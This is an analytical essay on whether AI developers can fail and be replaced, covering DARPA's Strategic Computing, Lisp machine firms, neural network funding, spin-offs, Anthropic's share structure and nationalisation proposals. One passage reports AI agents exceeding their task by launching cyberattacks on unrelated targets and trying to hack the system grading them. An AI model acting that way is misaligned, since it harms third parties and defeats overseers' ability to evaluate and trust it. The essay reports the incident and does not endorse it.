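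The American response was partly military. DARPA spent just over $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme between 1983 and 1993, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). The plan was a pyramid in which a shortfall in one layer would cause shortfalls in every layer above it. Better chips would make faster computers possible, the computers would run more intelligent software, and the software would control three military systems: a vehicle that steered itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a planning system for naval battles.

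Strategic Computing's planners had counted on a general-purpose expert system, a program that could store any specialist's knowledge as rules and reason with it, but nobody built one. Computer vision also disappointed, and DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. But the Navy got planning software that worked, and speech recognition met or exceeded its goals. A program for planning military transport was reportedly useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI.

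DARPA's managers serve short terms, which helps the agency drop old projects. In this programme the short terms did harm, because the parts of the pyramid had to fit together. Roland and Shiman describe at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme, none of which lasted long. One manager wanted to let the technology lead, another wanted the military systems to set the pace, and a later one thought nobody could coordinate research like this.

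By the early 1990s DARPA had given up on machine intelligence and moved towards fast computers for scientific problems. It had recognised its mistake, even though Friedman thought governments had no mechanism for doing so. But it avoided admitting it, and Congress never asked for an account of what the billion dollars had bought. Roland and Shiman recommend that Congress demand such an account whenever it pays for a project on this scale.

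### What the failed companies left behind

Strategic Computing also drew private investors into AI. Expert systems such as Stanford's MYCIN, which helped doctors diagnose blood infections, had impressed companies that wanted to keep the knowledge of retiring staff. AI researchers mostly wrote their programs in Lisp, a language McCarthy had designed in 1958, but ordinary computers ran Lisp slowly. People from MIT's AI laboratory therefore started two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., to sell expensive computers designed to run it.

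The market for Lisp machines collapsed in the late 1980s, once workstations from Sun Microsystems and other companies could run Lisp for much less money. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993. Customers were also finding that expert systems were brittle, because a small change in knowledge or practice could make one obsolete.

The Lisp machine companies were still inventing when they lost to cheaper general-purpose computers. Their exit gave customers a better deal on hardware but did not produce better AI.

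Little of the special hardware survived, but some of the ideas did. Lisp automatically frees memory that a program has finished with, and later languages such as Java adopted this feature. It came from the university research that the companies were built on, so it would probably have spread even if none of them had gone bankrupt. Expert systems also outlived many of the firms that sold them. The National Research Council cites an estimate that more than 12,000 were in use by the late 1990s, and programmers had built smaller ones into other kinds of software.

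In 1969 Michie and Howe set up Conversational Software, one of the first AI companies, to sell a programming language from Edinburgh. Demand was too low to cover its development costs and the company stopped trading, but British companies and universities used the language for a decade or more.

The founding of the Lisp machine companies may have had a larger effect than their collapse. The companies hired many of the best programmers from MIT's laboratory, where people had been used to sharing code. Richard Stallman, who stayed, was angry at the loss, and in 1983 he launched the GNU project. Much of today's free software descends from it.

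Public decisions also affected which companies failed. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two companies that the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum helped to found, had DARPA contracts to work towards a general-purpose expert system. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, then made clear that they would get no more contracts for this work. Both companies survived and went back to their earlier business.

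Thinking Machines, which made computers with thousands of processors, depended heavily on DARPA as a backer and customer. It filed for bankruptcy in 1994, a year after the official who had favoured it lost his job, and then became a software company. According to Roland and Shiman, some people believe that DARPA's support had sheltered it from the market for too long. Companies like this were private, but their fortunes are weak evidence about competitive markets because so much of their money came from one public agency.

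### How neural networks survived

Neural networks, the approach that later took over AI, owed little to the expert system companies. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. It adjusts the strength of its connections as it works through examples, until its answers are mostly right, without anyone writing rules for it. Frank Rosenblatt built an early one in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy, but in 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks could not do some very basic things, and most funders lost interest.

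Interest revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a way to train networks with several layers. Yann LeCun used it at AT&T's Bell Labs to read handwritten digits, and he says that machines using these networks were reading more than a tenth of American cheques by the late 1990s. But AT&T's break-up in 1996 put the researchers and the people who sold the cheque readers in different companies, and the work slowed. Universities and public institutes kept other lines of research going. In 1997, for example, Sepp Hochreiter in Munich and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano published a network with a much longer memory, which companies used for speech and translation almost twenty years later.

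Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked taking American military money. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), funded by governments and private donors, supported him there so he could spend more time on research. In 2004 it started a programme under Hinton that regularly brought together LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others. The budget was small and paid largely for meetings, but the members were struggling to get papers into conferences and needed colleagues who thought the work was worth doing.

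Sceptics of neural networks had good reasons. Computers were slow, there was little data to train on, and simpler methods often did just as well. A funder who insisted on results within three years would have dropped neural networks, and the evidence at the time would have supported that decision.

Long-term funding can also be wasted. In 1984 a consortium of American companies, formed in response to the Fifth Generation, began a project called Cyc under the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Its staff spent decades entering common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, but the project never came close to the general intelligence Lenat had hoped for. In 1990 it would have been hard to tell whether Cyc or neural networks deserved more patience, but people who praise long-term funding tend to remember neural networks, which succeeded.

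In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network in a competition to recognise objects in photographs. They had trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. Its error rate was about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the next best team. A few months later Google bought their new three-person company for a reported $44 million. Google and its competitors could then train far larger networks than any university could afford.

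### An incumbent that came back

In 2017 eight researchers at Google published a new design for neural networks, the transformer. Earlier networks for language usually read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once, so a company can divide the training among many chips and build much bigger models. Google used transformers to improve its search engine and translations, but OpenAI, a much smaller developer in San Francisco, turned them into a mass product when it released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

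Google had chatbots of its own by then. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, and his colleague Daniel De Freitas had pressed the company to release one. When it refused, they left in 2021 to found Character.AI. Google's managers said they were worried about safety and accuracy. They also had a very profitable search business that a chatbot could damage by making things up, while OpenAI had almost no existing business to put at risk. The need to change how people worked explains less of Google's hesitation, because the company already employed the kind of people who build chatbots.

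By 2023 all eight inventors had left Google, several of them to start companies. Google had fallen behind, but its recovery suggests that incumbents can repair themselves. In 2023 it merged its two main AI laboratories and released a new family of models, Gemini. The next year it paid Character.AI a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought Shazeer back. In late 2025 its Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on many public tests, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT.

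Google's recovery counts against the view that entrants simply replace incumbents. It fits Schumpeter's remark that competition disciplines firms before it attacks them, although here the attack came first. But Google had its own chips, a huge income and some of the world's best researchers, so most incumbents could not expect to recover as it did.

### Founders who disagreed with their employers

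New AI developers appeared without Google or OpenAI having to fail. The economist Steven Klepper found the same pattern in industries such as cars and semiconductors, where many of the most successful entrants were spin-offs. Their founders had left a leading firm, often because it would not pursue an idea they believed in.

Klepper and Peter Thompson modeled this in 2010. An employee and a manager see different evidence about an idea, and each trusts their own more. The employee leaves if the disagreement is large enough to make up for the cost of starting a firm. Suppose a product would cost $20 million to develop and would earn $100 million if it worked. A manager who gives it a 10 percent chance expects to lose $10 million and turns it down. An engineer who gives it a 40 percent chance expects to gain $20 million and will leave if setting up a company costs less than that, even though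 the manager's estimate may well be the right one.

In Klepper's data, more successful firms tended to produce more and better spin-offs. This fits poorly with the argument from decay, in which new firms matter because old ones are failing. New firms seem to learn a good deal from old ones that are doing well.

The Bakers and the founders of Character.AI fit Klepper's account closely. Anthropic also fits it, except that its founders disagreed with OpenAI mainly about safety and how far they could trust the company's leadership, rather than about whether a product would sell. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other senior staff left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. The group included leaders of the work on GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model.

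OpenAI was only partly a spin-off, since Sutskever came from Google but Altman and Elon Musk did not. The founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015 because they worried about what would happen if Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind the year before, came to control the most advanced AI. By 2020, OpenAI was itself an incumbent, and employees there had become worried.

Founders like these need the freedom to leave their employers and funding for what they do next. California, where both companies are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining or starting a competitor. Wealthy backers supplied the money. The important moves were by people leaving firms that survived, so a count of firms leaving the market would miss them.

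### Who makes the leading models now

Companies now make almost all the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts them from a list of notable models that the research group Epoch AI compiles, choosing those that advance the state of the art, attract many citations or have historical importance. For 2025 the list breaks down as follows:

| Who made the model | Number | Share |
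|---|---|---|
| Companies | 87 | 91.6% |
| Companies and universities together | 5 | 5.3% |
| Universities alone | 1 | 1.1% |
| Others | 2 | 2.1% |

Governments have no category of their own, so any model from a government laboratory is presumably among the two others. OpenAI made 19 of the models, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Since 2014 Google has made 191, more than twice as many as anyone else. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so small differences mean little, but the gap between companies and universities is too wide for that to matter. Cost is a likely reason for the gap, since the models that need the most computing power to train come from industry.

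The list names the organisation that trained each model, not those that funded the ideas behind it. A similar list for 1970 would have contained mostly work by universities and research institutes, funded largely by the US military. Public funders and CIFAR's donors supported neural network research and researchers through decades when there was little to sell. Companies, some of them new, then bought the computers and released the results to the public.

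Those were different jobs, and we cannot tell from a single history whether either side could have done the other's job. If DARPA had spent its billion dollars on neural networks in the 1980s, it might have saved the field twenty years, or found only that computers were still too slow. If nobody had founded OpenAI, Google might have released a chatbot a few months later, or kept it in the laboratory for another decade.

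## Can today's AI developers fail and be replaced?

The AI market shows signs of being able to renew itself. Customers can switch between leading models in an afternoon, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both start-ups within the past eleven years. However, both companies entered when a leading model cost far less to train.

### What it costs to enter

Hinton's students won the 2012 image competition with two graphics cards. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a rate that multiplies the cost more than thirtyfold in four years. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $417 billion in future leases for computing and other infrastructure when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. A newcomer could start with less,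 since it could operate on a smaller scale and developers also need computers to run their models for customers, but the figure gives an idea of the competition it would face.

Well-known researchers can still raise a lot of money. In 2025 Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, raised about $2 billion for her new company, Thinking Machines Lab (unrelated to the bankrupt computer maker of the 1990s), before it had a product. But that is about half a percent of the value of Anthropic's leases.

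A newcomer also has to get chips and cloud computing, often from companies with a stake in its competitors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it financing to help pay the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and has conditionally agreed to provide up to $10 billion more in financing. Although Google makes competing models, it profits if Anthropic does well, which probably makes Anthropic's supply of chips safer. A start-up without such ties has to wait behind companies that have them.

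Chinese developers are the main counterweight to American ones. Many of them publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run and adapt the models. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek put the computing cost of its latest model's final training run at $5.6 million. The figure left out staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of about 2,000 chips, but it was low enough to alarm investors in American AI. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as estimating that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

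Knowledge therefore spreads quickly from leaders to followers, whereas Akcigit and Ates think the rest of the American economy has slowed because knowledge spreads slowly there. Aghion and colleagues' model implies that rivals this close have strong reasons to innovate. Free AI models also limit what the leaders can charge for anything but their newest work.

Freely released models do less to create new leaders. A new company can build a business on last year's model, but developing next year's still takes substantial computing power. The companies that give models away also need money from other sources. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba sells cloud computing. If their owners decided to keep the best models private, much of this competitive pressure on the leading developers would disappear.

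### How start-ups leave

Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build models to compete with OpenAI's. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and paid a reported $650 million, mainly for a licence to its technology. Inflection survived and sold AI services to businesses, but it stopped trying to train leading models. Amazon made a similar deal with the start-up Adept that June, and Google followed with Character.AI in August. In 2025 Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, and hire its leaders, and another start-up bought the rest of the company.

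Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all formally stayed independent, so a count of exits would miss them. Britain's competition authority still decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection amounted to a merger. It let the deal stand because Inflection had been a weak competitor.

These deals move good researchers out of companies that cannot afford to use them. They also repay some investors, who may then be more willing to fund another start-up. But the researchers end up at incumbents, and Shazeer ended up at the one that had turned down his idea. Adept said that continuing with its plans would have meant devoting a lot of its attention to raising money. Even a very inventive start-up can drop out for that reason.

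A bigger company can absorb even a large AI developer. In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. Elon Musk controlled both companies, so the deal is not evidence that xAI had failed. It also gave xAI a parent with a profitable launch business. SpaceX raised $75 billion from the public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

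### Did the 2026 sell-off remove anyone?

Investors lost heavily on AI in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology stocks, fell 5.5 percent on 5 November alone (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Chip makers' shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026).

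By early December no leading developer had shut down or gone bankrupt. Anthropic had gone public during the slump, raising a record $81.3 billion by CBS News' count. Its shares ended their first day at just over $97, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The shares closed the next day at $88.91, still above the $83 IPO price.

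A fall in share price hurts a company when it next needs to sell shares or when lenders become nervous, but it doesn't reduce the cash the company already has. Zinner reports Anthropic's estimate that it will keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a concurrent private sale, equal to 28 percent of the cost of its future leases. The rest of the lease money has to come from customers, lenders or new shareholders. A developer in this position can easily survive a bad month, but a slump of several years could bankrupt it even if its models were the best in the world, because it would still owe the rent.

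### Would a government let a leading developer fail?

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for AI infrastructure, and then withdrew the remark. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout. He wrote that the United States had at least five major developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company should be allowed to fail if it got things wrong.

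Sacks made the market argument, but lenders have reason to doubt that a government would stick to it. Other companies expect income from a developer's leases, so its failure could spread to cloud providers, chip makers and banks. The armed forces may also depend on the developer's models. Three months before Sacks's statement, the same administration took a stake of about 10 percent in the struggling chip maker Intel.

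Such doubts can amount to a subsidy even if no rescue ever happens. Suppose lenders think a developer has a 5 percent chance of going bankrupt in a given year, and that they would then lose half their money. They will want about 2.5 percentage points of extra interest. If they come to believe that the government would repay them in half of such cases, they will want only 1.25 points. On $100 billion of debt, the developer saves $1.25 billion a year. A smaller company that nobody expects the government to rescue pays the full rate.

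Friedman made an exception for failing firms that can get a subsidy, and a leading AI developer might well be one. It is hard to know in advance which firms a government will rescue. The US government let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt in 2008 and rescued the insurer AIG the next day.

### Who can replace the managers?

Shareholders can replace a firm's managers without the firm failing, either by electing a new board or by selling to a buyer who will appoint one. Founders of technology companies often block this by issuing classes of shares with unequal voting rights and keeping most of the votes.

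*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Anthropic's five classes of shares. The public can buy only Class A shares, which together carry at most 49.9 percent of the vote. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide but no claim on profits. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportion as the public's. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three of the founders for 90 days.

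The seven founders have about 240 million Class A shares each. Going by Lichtenberg's other figures, the company has roughly 17 billion shares, so together they own about a tenth of it. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which would leave them with around 2 percent of the company and just over half of the votes.

They still do not control the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group whose job is to keep Anthropic to its mission of benefiting humanity, holds another single share and elects a majority of the directors. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists four directors for the trust and three for the founders. For one of the trust's four seats, a board committee can reject the trust's choice and let the staff vote on it. The trustees choose their successors.

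So the trust, but not ordinary shareholders, could bring about a change of chief executive at Anthropic. But formal power may not be enough to remove a chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

Other developers also limit what outside shareholders can do. The founders of Google and Meta hold special voting shares. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reports that Musk owns about 42 percent of SpaceX but has over 80 percent of the votes. These companies can still lose their customers to a better model, but their outside shareholders cannot impose a milder remedy.

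#### Does founder control harm older firms?

Economists have found that investors like founder control in young firms and dislike it in old ones. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) compared American firms that had unequal voting shares with similar firms that had one vote per share. At the end of the year in which they went public, the firms with unequal votes had a 14 percent higher Tobin's q, a measure of market value relative to assets. After seven to nine years they had fallen behind. Only about 20 percent switched to equal votes within a decade, so most founders kept control even after their firms' valuations had fallen behind.

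*Sticking Around Too Long* (Kim and Michaely, 2018) found that older firms with unequal votes became less innovative than comparable firms with equal votes. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026), which replaces that paper, found the opposite. It followed firms that switched between equal and unequal votes and compared them with firms that did not switch.

| | What they compared | Value of firms with unequal votes | Their innovation |
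|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Michaely | Firms of both kinds as they aged | 9% higher when young, then a steeper fall | Fell behind with age |
| Cremers and colleagues | Matched firms after going public | 14% higher at first, lower after 7–9 years | Not the main question |
| Kim and colleagues | Firms before and after a switch | Rose after the switch, with the gain gone after about ten years | Rose and stayed higher |

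How could founder control make a firm more inventive and, in the end, less valuable? In the model of Kim and colleagues, a founder decides at the start how much effort *x* to put in, and after *t* years the firm earns *x*e^(*gt*). The founder keeps a fraction of this for private benefits, such as pet projects:

b(t) = φ(1 − e^(−τt)).

Here φ is the largest fraction the founder can ever take, and τ is how quickly the fraction approaches that limit. If shareholders have equal votes, they can dismiss the founder as soon as the hard work is over. The founder expects this and works less hard.

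Suppose φ is 20 percent, τ is 0.1, and a founder who cannot be dismissed works hard enough to raise earnings by 10 percent. For about six years, shareholders receive more than they would have without a protected founder. By year 20, the founder is taking 17 percent of earnings and shareholders receive 9 percent less than they would have, although the firm still earns 10 percent more. If innovation depends on the founder's effort, it can therefore stay high while the shares become less attractive to investors.

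The newer study is more convincing because it compares each firm with its own past. Firms that switched had followed the same trend beforehand as those that did not. The gain came mostly from firms that started producing patents that others cited, rather than from patenting firms that produced more. But firms chose when to switch, possibly for reasons related to their prospects. Cremers and colleagues similarly warn that firms that investors are already excited about may find it easier to sell shares with few votes. Adams and Ferreira, who surveyed the field, still consider the evidence on value inconclusive, and found no sign that chief executives of such firms stay longer in office.

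If Anthropic followed the average pattern, investors would begin to lower their valuation of it between 2033 and 2035. But it is hardly an average firm. Patents also reveal little about AI developers, which keep many of their methods secret. And shareholders who want only profit would count spending on safety beyond what customers pay for as a founder's "private benefit."

### When a government removes a model

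On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers regained access on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode and reports that OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Anthropic lost two products for 19 days but did not come close to going out of business. The two products were its best models, so poor sales cannot explain their removal. A developer now has to satisfy officials as well as customers, and it may come to fare like the agencies that Lewis studied, which were more likely to close under a president from the other party.

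A government may have good reason to withdraw a product that sells well, as when regulators recall cars with faulty brakes before buyers learn of the fault. Whether this power improves AI depends on whether officials can recognise a dangerous model and whether they treat all developers alike. A 19-day withdrawal is too little evidence to judge either.

### Do customers and investors pay for safety?

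Customers choose a model because it does what they want at a price they can afford. They will pay for some kinds of safety. A bank, for example, does not want a model that leaks its clients' data. But customers have much less reason to pay for protecting strangers.

Suppose a bakery saves money on wiring and might one day burn down the street. Its customers judge it by the bread because they cannot see the wiring, and most of the people who would lose their homes buy their bread somewhere else. The bakery may do very well until the fire, while a careful competitor that charges more for the same loaf may close. Only an inspector, an insurer or an electrician who refuses to do the job would change this.

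In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes how a large group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He admits that the damage was minimal, but fears that a more capable group could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most victims of such an attack would not be customers of the company that caused it.

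Amodei thinks that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but that companies can also compete on safety. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains how this works in recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

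The mechanism is plausible because developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But the claim comes from Amodei, who heads a company that benefits from a reputation for safety, and he doesn't say how many practices have spread this way. The mechanism also works only for practices that candidates know about and care about more than pay. Amodei concedes that a company has more influence over the others if it is in the lead, and that staying there speeds up the whole field.

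### Should worried employees leave?

Hirschman thought that leaving an organisation and complaining about it affect each other. One of his first examples was the Nigerian railway, which lost freight to lorries even on long routes that should have suited trains, yet did not improve. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries instead of complaining, and their departure did not hurt the railway much because the government covered its losses.

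In 2026 AI developers faced both resignations and public warnings from staff who stayed. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), stayed but publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). On 8 October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged others to leave too, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

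Hirschman's railway example suggests a danger in this advice. If the most worried people leave first, those who remain will object less, and the company may become more reckless. The departures might hardly affect a developer with plenty of applicants and investors.

On the other hand, complaints carry little weight with managers who know that the person complaining will never leave. A resignation with a public explanation is also a kind of complaint, and it can reach legislators and future recruits who would never have heard an internal one. Amodei's account of recruitment supports Bengio to some extent, since it implies that companies notice when researchers choose to work elsewhere and say why.

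Hirschman pointed out that someone who quits an organisation may still have to live with the harm it does. Officials who disagreed with the Vietnam War knew this, and could keep telling themselves that they would do more good by staying, however bad things got. An employee of an AI developer can reason the same way for years.

The effect of employees leaving an AI developer depends largely on where they go. The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI partly over safety and created another competitor. Someone who leaves to inspect AI models for a government or an independent evaluator may have more influence than before. Employees also don't always use their power to push for caution. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in support of a chief executive whom the board no longer trusted, and many of them owned stakes whose value depended on the company's success.

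### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment and related work.

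Anthropic's six-week delay is evidence that competition does not force every developer to go as fast as it can. A delay that long could use up half of a three-month lead, and Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's share structure probably made the decision easier, because outside shareholders cannot vote out the founders for it. Anthropic also has some protection from shareholders' lawsuits because it is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that may legally weigh a public mission against profit. A developer that was running out of money might have been unable to afford the same delay, but Anthropic had just raised a record sum.

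The six-week pretraining delay may do little to slow AI down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect it to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they suspect their model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The forecasters think more of a second commitment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve later ones. If developers did this throughout the period when AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. These forecasts come from a model with very wide margins of error, but it would be surprising if the pretraining delay set AI back by much more than six weeks.

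Lifland and his colleagues believe that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. No company could sustain that alone, and America's lead over China is much too short for the country to do it alone either. Amodei also wants more than voluntary delays. In his September essay, he asked developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to release better products more slowly.

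## Should a public body develop the most advanced AI?

Nationalisation transfers ownership or control of a private company to the state. In June 2026 Donald Trump said the US government might take shares in leading AI developers, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Others want the state to own developers outright, or to build a competitor.

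If Friedman was right, a public developer that fell behind would ask for more money instead of closing. But the proposals differ in how much they would protect a developer from failure, and some supporters care about other things more than fast innovation.

### Nationalising developers that fail

In their August 2026 essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed that the government take over the two companies only if investors gave up on them. They point out that a leading model costs a great deal to train and is out of date within months, while competitors' similar models, some of them free, keep prices low. A developer could therefore be very useful to the public and still never repay its investors.

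Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. The researchers would work in something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress. Local or regional utilities would run the data centres and charge for their use, much as they do for water.

This is almost the opposite of Friedman's advice, since the government would rescue enterprises that had failed in the market. The best defence of a rescue is that a firm can do valuable work and still go bankrupt because it cannot collect enough money for it. Governments pay for basic research for the same reason. But the free models that make the leading developers unprofitable also reduce what the public would lose if those developers closed. People could switch to a slightly older model at no charge, so a rescue would mostly pay for future advances.

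The plan might produce fewer big advances. Schneier and Sanders want to save money and energy by ending the companies' duplicate training runs. Suppose three developers each spend $10 billion on a run, and each tries a different idea with a 30 percent chance of a big advance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. A public body that paid for only one run would save $20 billion but have a 30 percent chance. If all three developers were trying the same idea, though, the extra runs would add nothing. The similarity of today's models suggests a fair amount of duplication.

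So far investors have not rejected Anthropic, which raised a record sum from them in November.

### Could a government hire the researchers?

The economist Tyler Cowen argued against nationalisation in "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", a March 2026 column for The Free Press. According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he mainly doubts that governments are able to do the work. He argues that the best researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, that governments have a poor record with advanced software, and that private companies built the strongest models even in China.

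This objection applies even if a public developer would not decay over time. If Cowen is right, the developer would be behind on its first day, and the threat of closure would not help it hire anyone.

Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, makes a similar case in *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026). One of his examples is HealthCare.gov, the American health insurance website, which barely worked when it opened in 2013 despite years of preparation. But private contractors built most of the site, so its failure, like the expense of NASA's rocket, is as much evidence about how governments buy things as about what public employees can do.

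Schneier and Sanders would bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service and let anyone who objected leave. That could leave the laboratories they want to save without researchers. A government could pay more by copying the US Energy Department, which hires contractors to run nearly all its national laboratories, so most of the scientists are not civil servants. Even so, voters might not accept salaries in the tens of millions. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) calls the workforce the biggest hurdle and denies that a government could overcome it just by "cutting a bigger check".

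China's behaviour supports Cowen's concern. Its government has far fewer objections to public ownership, yet the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that Beijing prefers to steer private developers through computing power, government purchases and technical standards. If Beijing took over a developer, the best researchers might leave and the rest might spend more time reporting to officials.

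### A government project for an emergency

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. In "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that Chinese spies could steal a start-up's model weights, and that competing companies would struggle to give up part of their lead for safety. He also thinks no chief executive should command what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world.

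Aschenbrenner thought the AI companies might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Defense Department, as Boeing does, without the state necessarily buying them. He wrote that he was "under no illusions about the government", but still thought its involvement was better than leaving superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) to start-ups.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* objects that electricity was also essential to armies and never had a Manhattan Project. The comparison has limits, because an enemy could not gain a decisive lead by copying one file from a power company. The merged project Aschenbrenner predicted did not exist by early December 2026, but his deadline had not yet passed.

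The argument about decay has little force against a project that lasts only a few years. But a merger would end competition between American developers, so the project would depend on foreign rivals for competitive pressure. Aschenbrenner expects private companies to develop civilian uses once the danger has passed, but he gives no date for closing the project.

### What the Manhattan Project and Apollo left behind

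The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in about three years, and Apollo put people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. Live Science's *Obama's Energy Plan Faces Tough Road, History Suggests* gives their average annual costs, in 2008 dollars, as $4.4 billion for the Manhattan Project and $7 billion for Apollo. Each took about 0.4 percent of America's output in its peak years. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, put that share at about $100 billion a year today. Anthropic's future leases alone would cost as much as four years of spending at that rate.

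The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program could do well without a market. Each had a single customer, the government, and did not need many people and firms to adopt what it made, as the economists David Mowery and Richard Nelson and the policy researcher Ben Martin pointed out in a 2010 paper described in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* American energy research in the 1970s did need wide adoption, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* notes that it is generally regarded as less successful. The energy research also had less money, so the lack of a single customer may not be the whole reason.

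AI is closer to energy in this respect. A government can tell whether a bomb explodes or an astronaut comes home, but no single test can show whether a model helps nurses, programmers and schoolchildren. Chessen and Martell prefer Apollo as an example because it was public and civilian. They want the government to help small businesses adopt AI and to fund technical approaches that companies neglect. Such funding, which neural networks once needed, would add variety instead of replacing one developer with another.

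Most of the projects' institutions continued after the projects ended. In 1947 a permanent civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the Manhattan Project's work. The project's Los Alamos laboratory still designs nuclear weapons, but it has also taken on new work, including GenBank, the public database of DNA sequences, which began there in 1982.

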